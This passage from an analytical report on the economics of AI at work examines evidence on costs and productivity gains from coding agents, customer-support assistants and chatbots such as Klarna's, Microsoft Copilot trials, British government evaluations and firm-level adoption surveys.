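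*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T had capped employees' AI use, and Amazon had dropped a leaderboard that ranked staff by it. Uber had used up its AI budget in four months. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a senior Uber executive said the productivity gains weren't clear enough to justify the cost, and that the company then limited each employee's AI spending to $1,500 a month.

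Landymore cites an index by Ramp, a business payment card company, in which the heaviest-spending firms paid far more than that, about $7,500 per employee a month. A developer who costs $16,000 a month would have to produce 47% more to cover it. At another firm, one employee spent over $150,000 in a month, more than the cost of nine such developers.

In a Bain survey reported by Axios, 40% of companies had cut their costs by less than 10% with AI, though the survey covered every use of AI, not only coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the complaint about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Vincent Gusdorf of the credit-rating agency Moody's said it is "very easy to create something you don't need with AI".

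Landymore also suggests that tokens may never be cheaper than they are now, because vendors sell them at a loss. But Anthropic's accounts show that its customers as a group pay far more than it costs to serve them.

Vendors responded by comparing cost per task instead of cost per token. Rijo found an example in the prospectus, where Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40%. If that reduction holds for a developer's whole workload, the $1,500 bill falls to $900 and the break-even gain for a $16,000 developer falls from 9.4% to 5.6%.

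Some large companies are cutting their own costs by using smaller models and adding routers, programs that send only the hardest requests to the most expensive model, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, wants to go further and reserve the heaviest use for the engineers who get the most out of it.

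Cost per task is a better guide than cost per token, but it can still be misleading if it counts attempts instead of accepted work. Suppose one agent costs $5 per attempt and developers accept half of its changes, while another costs $8 and they accept 95%. If checking each attempt takes 15 minutes, or $25 of a developer's time, an accepted change costs $60 with the first agent and about $35 with the second. Checking accounts for most of the cost in both cases.

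## Customer support: gains where output can be counted

Every customer support case begins with a customer who wants something fixed, whereas a count of pull requests measures how much code programmers finish but not whether anyone needed it. Companies routinely record how long each support case took, whether the problem was solved and how the customer rated the help. They also know what an hour of support costs, often because a contractor bills them for it.

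Firms use AI in customer support both as an assistant that suggests replies to the person handling the case and as a chatbot that answers the customer directly. Researchers have measured the effect of assistants quite carefully, but the best-known figures for chatbots come from a company that runs one.

### An assistant that suggests replies

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers for a large company that sells business software to small firms. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions in chats averaging about 40 minutes. The AI assistant in the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-3 model, followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. Its developer had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers.

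The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT, so the results come from a much weaker model than firms use today.

Simply comparing workers who had the assistant with those who never received it would have exaggerated the benefit. Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 cases an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by those without it. But the workers who received it were already resolving 2.0 an hour, and support workers improve with experience even without an assistant.

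The researchers could separate the tool's effect from these differences because the company introduced it in stages. Only two people ran the training, in small groups, so members of the same team started in different months. The researchers could then compare the change in a worker's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among workers without it. For example, a worker might go from 2.0 to 2.5 cases an hour after getting the tool, while similar colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2 because tax season has ended and the questions are easier. The estimated effect would then be 0.3 cases an hour, not 0.5. After also adjusting for length of service, the researchers found a gain of 0.30 cases an hour, or 15%.

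This method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. The estimate would be too high if managers had given the tool first to workers who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, the researchers used the date each worker's team first got the tool instead of the worker's own start date, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55 cases an hour. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, but its control-group records were missing, so the researchers compared the pilot group with all other workers without the tool. The assistant almost certainly helped, but the 15% estimate is less precise than it looks.

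### Large gains for beginners and almost none for the best

Workers with the assistant finished chats 3.7 minutes sooner on average and handled more of them at once. The share of cases resolved rose slightly, from a base of 82%, and customer satisfaction hardly changed, so these gains didn't come from giving worse answers.

The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more cases an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that workers with the tool and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months. (Many articles still quote an average gain of 14%, and 34% for novices, from the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.)

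This is probably because the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, who therefore had little to learn from it. Those workers' resolution rates and customer ratings even fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies.

Among workers with under six months' service, the assistant was also associated with a drop in the quit rate of about 10 percentage points, from 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that replacing a support worker in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on speed. A worker quits only once, so the study couldn't compare the same worker's quitting before and after getting the tool, and the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

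### A randomised trial at Alibaba

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report much smaller gains at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 support workers, chosen at random from 5,940 with less than a year's service. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes, and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba.

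The effect was small partly because workers used the suggestions in only 29% of their chats on an average day. Using them had an estimated effect about four times as large, but still shortened chats by only 4%.

Taobao's support work probably left less room for improvement. Its staff follow standard procedures for refunds and exchanges, sometimes have to wait for a seller to respond, and already had a searchable library of replies. Every customer also starts with a chatbot, so staff see only the cases it couldn't settle.

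Customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of chats, and access to the assistant had no detectable effect on that rate. A company that measured only speed and ratings would have recorded an improvement in service even though just as many customers still had their problem.

As at the software company, the best workers did slightly worse with the tool. Ni and colleagues found that the top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers return. These workers handle several chats at once, and they stayed away from each chat for longer when they used the assistant.

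### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, had AI answer customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's support chats. According to the press release in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time staff, matched them on customer satisfaction, and cut repeat inquiries by 25% and the time to settle a request from 11 minutes to under two.

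Hogg (2024) reported in *Fortune* that Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year. At 2.3 million conversations a month, this is about $1.45 per conversation.

The claims about time and staff are hard to reconcile. To handle 2.3 million chats a month, 700 people working 160 hours each would have to finish about 20 an hour. If each chat took 11 minutes, each person would have to handle nearly four at once, compared with an average of 2.7 at Taobao. Either the 11 minutes included time spent waiting for a reply, or the chatbot mostly took quick questions. If it mostly took quick questions, comparing its two minutes with the old 11 exaggerates how much faster it was.

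If the times are right, though, customers saved nine minutes on each of 2.3 million conversations a month. That adds up to 345,000 hours a month, none of which appears in Klarna's accounts.

Klarna's costs were already falling before it launched its chatbot in February 2024. Fintech Takes reports that spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, and to $203 million in 2024. Those are drops of 16% in the year before the launch and 15% in the year of the launch. The decline didn't speed up after the chatbot arrived, though costs might have levelled off without it.

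The same problem affects Klarna's claim, reported by Customer Experience Dive, that its support cost per transaction fell from 32 cents in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025. The chatbot was not in use for about half of that period.

### Klarna's return to hiring

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, an online book. Klarna began hiring support staff again, on flexible remote terms. The book argues that this was an adjustment rather than the retreat from AI that many headlines described, since the chatbot kept its existing work and the new staff took emotional or complicated cases.

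Klarna's later claims fit the book's account better. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. If that is the total since launch, it comes to about $34 million a year, less than the $40 million Klarna had forecast. His remark about quality is harder to reconcile with the 2024 claim that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with people.

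Klarna's support costs have since started rising. Klarna (2026) spent $55 million on customer service and operations in the first quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier, and $58 million in the second quarter, up 14%. At the first-half pace, it would spend $226 million in 2026, more than in 2024.

Klarna also had 8% more customers in the second quarter than a year before, and the value of their purchases was up 18%. Revenue grew by 27%, which reduced support and operations costs from about 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%. That share may not keep falling, because Klarna reported that revenue growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter.

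Klarna's chatbot may be saving money even though costs rose. If it saves $15 million a quarter, for example, the second-quarter bill would have been $73 million without it. But nobody can observe what Klarna would have spent, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare workers who had an AI tool with workers who didn't.

### How the saving reaches the firm

A support department can turn saved time into money more easily than most other departments because it has a certain number of problems to handle and usually has no reason to seek more. If workers resolve 15% more cases an hour, the same cases take about 13% fewer hours, and the firm can stop paying for the hours saved.

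A firm can often cut its support hours without dismissing anyone. Industry estimates cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put staff turnover in call centres at 60% a year, or about 5% a month. A firm that stopped replacing people who left could reduce its hours by 13% in less than three months, or a little longer if the AI tool leads more people to stay.

Many firms also use outside contractors for customer support. A client that pays by the hour saves money from AI as soon as it can order fewer hours. If it pays by the case, the contractor keeps the saving until the client negotiates a lower price.

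Workers may also share in the gains. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay, and believed the assistant had raised some of those bonuses. They warned that the company could raise its targets if too many people met them.

Some of the saving may disappear if support becomes quick and pleasant, because people who now put up with a fault to avoid a long wait would ask for help. The firm would then handle more cases, and more of the benefit would go to its customers.

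### Payment per resolved case

Some vendors charge for results instead of seats or tokens. Intercom, which makes support software, launched its Fin chatbot in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved case. Under this kind of contract, the client pays no fee for cases the chatbot passes to a person.

This protects the client from paying for failed attempts, as long as the contract has a sensible definition of "resolved". Suppose a vendor charges $1 per resolved case for a chatbot with the same rate of repeat contacts as Taobao's staff. If the contract counts every chat that ends without a request for a person, 100 such chats cost $100. If it excludes chats where the customer returns within three days, they cost $62. Under either definition, a case counts as resolved if the customer gives up and never comes back.

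Probably less than half of the fee goes to the model's developer. At OpenAI's October prices, an exchange of the size assumed earlier for Airbnb's assistant costs 3 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol. A case with five such exchanges would cost the software vendor 15 cents, leaving it 85 cents of a $1 fee for other costs and profit.

### The cost of a contact, with and without AI

Subtracting the $1 fee from the average cost of a human contact overstates the saving, as an invented example shows. A firm receives 10,000 contacts a month, which cost an average of $6 each when people handle them all. The chatbot can settle 6,000 of them, but these are the simpler ones, which cost only $5 each for staff to handle. The other 4,000 cost $7.50 each, plus 50 cents when staff have to read the chatbot's conversation before taking over.

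The chatbot also makes mistakes. Of the 6,000 customers it apparently helped, 600 come back and need a person after all. Another 60 leave the firm but would have stayed if a person had answered, and each would have brought in $100 in future profit. The firm also spends $3,000 a month keeping the chatbot's information up to date.

| Invented example, per month | People answer everything | Chatbot answers first |
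|---|---|---|
| Staff time on simpler cases | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Staff time on harder cases | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| Vendor's fee | $0 | $6,000 |
| Keeping information up to date | $0 | $3,000 |
| Profit lost with departing customers | $0 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$60,000** | **$50,000** |

Comparing $1 with $6 suggests a saving of $5 on each of 6,000 cases, or $30,000. The firm actually saves $10,000.

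Even this assumes that the firm can stop paying for all $25,000 of the staff time it no longer needs. The chatbot's other costs come to $15,000, so the firm must stop paying for at least 60% of that time to break even. That is realistic with contractors on monthly terms, but much harder with a small team of permanent employees who also do other work.

The result also depends heavily on what a customer is worth. If each is worth $100, the firm could lose 160 customers a month, or 2.7% of those the chatbot supposedly helped, before the saving disappeared. If each is worth $500, losing the same 60 would cost $30,000 and leave the firm $14,000 a month worse off than without the chatbot. A bank therefore has reason to pass cases to a person much sooner than a shop that sells phone covers.

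## Office assistants: time saved without a measured output

A support manager can count solved cases, but most office work has no comparable unit of output. A policy adviser may spend a week answering email, sitting in meetings and rewriting one paper, and nobody records how much that produced. Researchers who study AI in offices have therefore mostly measured time, either from software logs or by asking people.

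### Price and seats

Much of the evidence concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts replies in Outlook, summarises meetings in Teams and writes documents in Word. It costs $30 per user per month at full price, though many customers get 20–40% off, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company.

In July 2026, Microsoft told investors that it had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats (Microsoft, 2026), twice the 15 million it had announced in January (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). That was about 7% of the 450 million business subscribers it had in January (Foley, 2026). Microsoft gave no new total in October but said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

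Thirty million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year at full price, or $6.5 billion at a 40% discount. That is only 2–3% of Microsoft's annual revenue of $331 billion.

The price is also low for the buyer, as it is for the non-coding Claude users who cost their employers less than $75 a month. Copilot's $30 monthly fee equals the cost of 36 minutes of work by an employee who costs $50 an hour, so it has to free less than two useful minutes per working day to cover that. A firm can reasonably buy it on a hunch that it saves time, and has little financial reason to check afterwards.

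### A trial in 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised test, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months during the first year that such tools were spreading. Each firm set aside some of its Copilot licences and recruited more workers than there were licences. A random draw decided who got one. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in each program. Dillon and Jaffe work for Microsoft.

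| Per worker per week | Before the trial | Effect of being offered Copilot | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in Outlook | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
| Writing in Word | 1.6 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
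| Documents completed | 0.8 | no clear change | no clear change |

The draw determined who was offered Copilot, but workers chose how much to use it. The 1.3 hours comes from comparing everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't. To estimate the effect on regular users, the researchers assumed that the offer had no effect on anyone else. The estimates of 1.3 and 3.6 hours imply that about 36% of those offered Copilot became regular users (1.3 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.36).

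A later version of the paper counts more people as users and reports a much smaller effect for them. In the second half of the trial, the 80% of workers who used Copilot at all spent about two fewer hours a week on email. The average reduction for everyone offered Copilot was 1.4 hours, according to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, so the overall effect had hardly changed. The effect per user fell mostly because the researchers divided a similar saving among more people. If occasional users also saved some time, the earlier estimate of 3.6 hours was too high.

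A firm that pays for a licence for everyone offered the tool should estimate its value from the average time saved across that whole group. That average is 1.3 hours a week, or 58 hours over 45 working weeks, worth about $2,900 at $50 an hour. A licence costs $360 a year, so the firm recovers the fee if it puts 12% of the saved time to use, before any spending on training or checking.

But nearly a quarter of the time saved was outside working hours. An employee who no longer answers email at nine in the evening is better off, but the employer probably gains nothing, except perhaps a less tired employee. Excluding those hours raises the threshold to 16%.

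Nobody knows what the workers did with the rest. Those offered Copilot gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", meaning stretches of at least half an hour in the working day with no activity in Outlook. Someone could spend such a stretch on difficult analysis or on a break. They completed no more documents than before, though documents are a poor measure of output for people who finish fewer than one a week.

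### Habits that one worker can change

Copilot cut the time people spent on email but not on meetings, even though they used it most in Teams. One explanation Dillon and colleagues consider is that people do more of a task when it becomes easier. If Copilot takes the notes, for example, a team may use its meetings to draft documents together, and the extra work would cancel out the time saved.

They favour the other explanation, that a worker can change how she handles her own inbox without asking anyone, but can't shorten a meeting unless her colleagues agree. She can, however, leave early and read the summary later, and workers with Copilot did join late or leave early slightly more often.

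The results for documents fit this explanation fairly well. Regular users finished co-written documents about 25% sooner, in nine days instead of twelve, perhaps because Copilot helped them keep up with their co-authors' edits. Documents they wrote alone took as long as before, and nobody took on responsibility for more of them.

If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should have a larger effect in teams where many people have it. The researchers found no significant difference between workers with many licensed colleagues and workers with few. This was a weak test, because even in the half with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence.

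Firms now buy Copilot for entire workforces. Volkswagen, for example, plans to give it to more than 330,000 employees. A repeat of the trial could therefore test the idea properly, although someone would still have to decide to cancel meetings even if every employee had Copilot.

### Two British government evaluations

The British government tested Copilot on civil servants in late 2024 and published two evaluations that seem to disagree. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users across twelve organisations saved 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve, studied its own staff separately. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found no evidence that time savings had led to higher productivity.

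| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Responses | 7,115 survey answers | 300 one-week diaries |
| What staff estimated | Minutes saved on an average day | Time for each task, with and without Copilot |
| Unused output and extra tasks | Not deducted | Counted as time lost |
| Staff without Copilot | None | Six interviewed, five given test tasks |

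In the larger trial, staff reported their time saved by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't respond had saved nothing, the average saving would be about 9 minutes.

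In the department's more detailed diaries, staff listed each use of Copilot during the week, how long the task took, and how long they thought it would have taken without the tool. If they threw the result away, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as a loss. This made a large difference for some tasks. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

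Counting all extra work as a loss can understate the benefits. An official who has Copilot summarise a research paper she would never have read may learn something useful from it. But this method avoids valuing a dashboard made in half an hour at two days' pay when nobody would have spent two days building it by hand.

The two evaluations give surprisingly similar estimates of time saved. Multiplying the department's adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of times staff recorded it gives about 610 hours across the 300 diaries, or two hours per person for the week (roughly 24 minutes a day). Without the adjustments, the total would be more than twice as large.

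The evaluations reached different conclusions because they followed up on the time savings differently. The Government Digital Service said it couldn't identify how people had spent the time they saved, though it reported that over 70% of users agreed Copilot had increased the time they spent on more strategic work. The department interviewed colleagues without a licence, who had noticed no improvement in the work of those with one. Some users said they had spent the saved time on more valuable work, while others mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime walk.

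This is weak evidence against a productivity gain. Six people were unlikely to notice a saving of 24 minutes a day in someone else's work, and the department says that productivity was not a key aim of its evaluation. Neither study measured output, so neither can show whether it increased.

There are also reasons to doubt the time estimates. The department timed eleven people doing set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. But they took 25 minutes over a spreadsheet analysis that the others finished in 21, and made more mistakes, even though people had reported in the diaries that they saved time on data analysis. In a group this small, differences in skill could explain any of these results. Still, the mismatch between the diaries and the timings resembles METR's study, in which programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had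 slowed them down.

The diaries also differ from Dillon and colleagues' logs on which tasks saved time. About half of the 610 hours saved in the diaries came from summarising meetings and drafting reports, and only a tenth from email. Part of the difference may be real, since an official who no longer types up minutes saves time that a record of meeting hours would miss. People may also remember impressive uses better than small ones.

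Large public bodies have bought Copilot anyway. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists the British tax authority, which took part in the cross-government trial, among the customers with more than 50,000 seats. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial that, according to Microsoft, saved employees 43 minutes a day. If all of that time were usable, it would equal the work of about 48,000 extra full-time staff. Hospitals count appointments and operations, so even a quarter of that gain should be visible in those counts.

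### Poor work that colleagues must repair

A worker who saves time by writing a report with AI may leave its readers to work out what it means. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. They surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), 40% had received workslop in the past month, and recipients spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece, at a cost of $186 a month per employee.

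Only about $31 of the $186 is an extra cost of AI. Alex Liebscher of BetterUp told AB magazine that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than readers would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. The $186 seems to apply only to people who receive workslop, because $186 a month for everyone at a firm of 10,000 would come to $22 million a year, and Fortune gives just over $9 million. Averaged over all employees, the extra cost is about $12 a month.

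The $12 is small next to the value of the time Dillon and colleagues measured, though it adds 40% to the price of a $30 seat. Like the British figures, it depends on people's guesses about what would have happened without AI. BetterUp also has an interest in a large number, because it sells training as a remedy. But the $12 leaves out mistakes that no reader catches, and one wrong figure in a briefing could cost more than a year of licences.

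Some of the annoyance is about fairness. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 survey respondents, or 18.9%, said AI shifted work to the recipient. One hated getting AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, because "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

Studies that measure only the sender's time don't count any extra time recipients spend reading emails written with Copilot. In a randomised trial, that extra time could even make Copilot look better, because colleagues in the comparison group would spend longer on email and the gap between the groups would widen. The effect on Dillon and colleagues' results was probably slight, because few people in each team had Copilot.

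AI can also change how often colleagues talk to each other. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports an experiment in which using AI for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, unless they used it in a shared workspace that colleagues could see. Fewer questions mean fewer interruptions for experienced staff, which would appear as a gain in a time study. New staff may learn less as a result, though this would take years to show.

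### Agents that finish whole tasks

Sellers and supporters of office AI can fairly object that this evidence is about an older kind of product. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) observes that the well-known productivity studies it reviews all tested tools that complete text or hold a conversation. The Copilot that Dillon and colleagues and the British government tested was also this kind of tool. Microsoft added agents partway through the cross-government trial, but the evaluators left them out of the evaluation.

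In June 2026 Microsoft released Cowork, an agent for tasks with several steps, to all its business customers. The older Copilot could summarise an email about last month's sales, while an agent can be told to collect the figures, build the spreadsheet and write the report. This could save far more time, and it might avoid some of the coordination problem, because one person could finish work that used to pass through three. It also leaves more to check, and the person checking hasn't done any of the steps. The mistakes in the department's spreadsheet test are a poor guide to how often an agent would make errors, because models have improved greatly since 2024.

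Field research on agents is further along where output is easy to count. Microsoft engineers merged about 24% more pull requests after they adopted coding agents. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial at Alibaba in August 2024 with 647 support workers and more than 680,000 chats. A randomly chosen 302 of the workers supervised an agent that handled suitable chats, while the others handled every chat themselves. Alibaba paid workers for each suitable chat whether or not the agent had handled it, so workers who could supervise several chats at once could earn more.

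A similar office trial would need to measure something other than chats, such as monthly reports that a manager accepts without corrections. It would also have to randomly assign the agent to whole teams, or it would have the same problem with meetings as the Copilot trial.

Firms may soon have more reason to run such trials, because agents cost more than assistants. In July, Microsoft began charging for Cowork by use, on top of the seat fee, and the number of Copilot customers paying for use grew by more than 75% in the following quarter. Millward reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expects office customers to adopt this kind of pricing more slowly than programmers did. An agent that adds $300 a month for an employee who costs $50 an hour would have to free six hours of useful work a month to pay for itself, on top of the 36 minutes needed to cover the seat fee.

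## Whole firms: how much of the saved time reaches output, profit and pay

Researchers need data on whole firms, from company accounts, tax records or managers, to tell whether a firm sold more, earned more or paid its workers more. Records of how long workers spend on email don't contain that information.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of American firms that use AI range from about a fifth to more than three-quarters. The lowest come from the Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of employers every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17–20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a government working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter.

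The Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use "in producing goods or services", so a restaurant that used ChatGPT for its bookkeeping could reasonably answer no. Poleg charts the two wordings separately because part of the later rise comes from the new question.

Ramp, the payment card company, instead measures the share of its business customers that pay for AI by card or invoice, which was about 45% in late 2025. Payment records are firmer evidence than managers' recollections, but Ramp's customers probably buy more technology than the average firm. Its index also misses firms whose staff use only free or personal accounts.

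The highest estimates come from surveys of executives. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms overall and 78% of US firms used AI.

| US measure | What counts as using AI | How firms count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
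| Census Bureau | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | Equally | Just over 21% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Ramp | A payment for an AI product through Ramp | Equally, Ramp customers only | About 45% (late 2025) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Current use of any technology on a list | By number of employees | 78% (November 2025) |

At the end of 2025 the Census figure was 18%, 60 points below the executives' figure. Part of the gap comes from weighting, because most American firms are tiny and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that weighting firms by number of staff, as the American executive survey does, raises the 18% to 32%.

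The survey's list of technologies probably explains much of the rest. Besides chatbots, executives could tick image generation, robotics, self-driving vehicles or machine learning for data processing, and the question wasn't limited to a two-week period. Only 41% of firms across the four countries said they used language models to generate text.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them must work at firms whose managers would say the business doesn't use it.

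All these measures record whether a firm uses AI but not how much. A firm where one clerk asked a chatbot a question counts as a user, and so does a software company that spends thousands of dollars a month on AI for each programmer. Adoption figures are therefore a poor guide to how large an effect to expect.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues also asked how AI had changed sales volume per employee over the past three years. Of the respondents, 89% reported no change, and more than 90% reported no effect on the number of staff.

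The executives chose from five bands: a rise or fall of more than 5%, a rise or fall of less than 5%, or no impact. The researchers counted the smaller changes as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years.

An answer of "no impact" is weak evidence that the effect was exactly zero. Sales per employee can move by several percent a year because of prices, orders or staff turnover, and few executives could detect a half-percent gain from AI. If every firm that reported no impact had gained 0.5%, the true average would be about 0.7%, more than double the published figure. Sales per employee also wouldn't change if staff did the same work in fewer hours.

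But executives would surely have noticed gains of 10%. So AI had not transformed the typical firm by the end of 2025, even though most of the executives' firms used it.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and by 2.3% in the United States. Still, 60% expect no effect, while 12% expect a gain of more than 5%. Assuming those larger gains average 7.5%, that 12% of firms accounts for nearly two-thirds of the overall average.

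They also expect AI to cut employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8%, so firms plan to take about half of the gain as extra output and half as a smaller workforce. In Britain, executives who expected cuts said about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people. American employees instead expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Yotzov and colleagues defend these forecasts by saying that executives in their surveys accurately predict their own sales and staffing a year ahead. Predicting the effect of a new technology over three years is harder. TechInformed reports that in 2023 American firms expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their predictions had become accurate by late 2025, although they covered AI use rather than the gains from it.

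### The claim that 95% of organisations get no return

*The GenAI Divide* (2025) gave a better-known figure that looks worse, stating that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. The paper came from MIT's NANDA project, which develops ways for AI agents to work together. Its researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

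The 95% refers to tools built or adapted for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into regular use and seen what users or executives considered a lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, which is a decent rate for new business software.

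The figure also leaves out ordinary chatbots, which about 40% of organisations had deployed. A law firm whose staff saved two hours a week with ChatGPT would count as a failure if it had no custom tool. The sample was 52 organisations, so 5% is only two or three. The report supports the narrower claim that, by mid-2025, few large AI projects had produced a profit that managers could identify. NANDA had some interest in that conclusion, because the remedy it proposed was the kind of agent it works on.

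Its findings on back-office work have received less attention. Firms put much of their AI budget into sales and marketing, but the clearest savings came from ending contracts with outside suppliers, such as call centres, document processors and advertising agencies. Some firms, by their own account, saved $2 million to $10 million a year this way. It is plausible that these savings were the clearest, because cancelling a contract lowers costs the next month.

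### A 4% gain in European firms

AI's effects look more favourable in company accounts than in executives' answers. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4% at European firms that adopt it, without reducing employment in the short run. The researchers, from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, matched the latter's survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 American ones with financial statements.

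Productive firms are more likely to buy new technology, so simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore matched each European firm with American firms of the same size and sector that had similar management, investment, innovation and outside finance. They then predicted whether the European firm used AI from the share of those American firms that did.

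Suppose one Portuguese manufacturer resembles a group of American firms in which half use AI, and another resembles a group in which a fifth do. Suppose also that European firms like the first manufacturer are 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms like the second, and 1% more productive after other adjustments. The method attributes the 1% difference in productivity to the 25-point difference in AI use, which implies that adopting AI raises a firm's productivity by 1% divided by 0.25, or 4%.

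A Portuguese firm's good year can't affect whether its American counterparts adopt AI, which is the advantage of this method. But the method works only if the American adoption rate is related to the European firm's productivity through AI alone. The researchers match firms on size, management and investment, all of which can raise productivity directly. They adjust for country, sector, year and financial differences, but if good management still accounts for some of the gap, the 4% estimate is too high.

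The survey also asked about "big data analytics and AI technologies", which covers much more than chatbots. This may help explain why 4% is so far above the executives' 0.29%. The executives counted only what they attributed to AI over three years, while a comparison of accounts can also include the effects of older data systems and the equipment firms bought alongside them. The gain so far from language models alone is probably less than 4%.

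Only part of the gain in output per worker becomes profit. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment and software, and find that firms that adopt AI pay higher wages. Suppose a worker's annual output rises from €100,000 to €104,000. If the extra equipment and software cost €2,500 a year and the worker's pay rises by €1,000, the firm keeps €500 of the extra €4,000.

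The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. Large firms were also more likely to adopt AI, with 45% using it compared with 24% of firms with 10 to 49 employees. Small firms may lack the data, software or training budget to benefit much from the same tools.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Denmark has the best records for checking whether saved time leads to higher pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to the Danish tax authorities' monthly records of pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should help a lot, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks.

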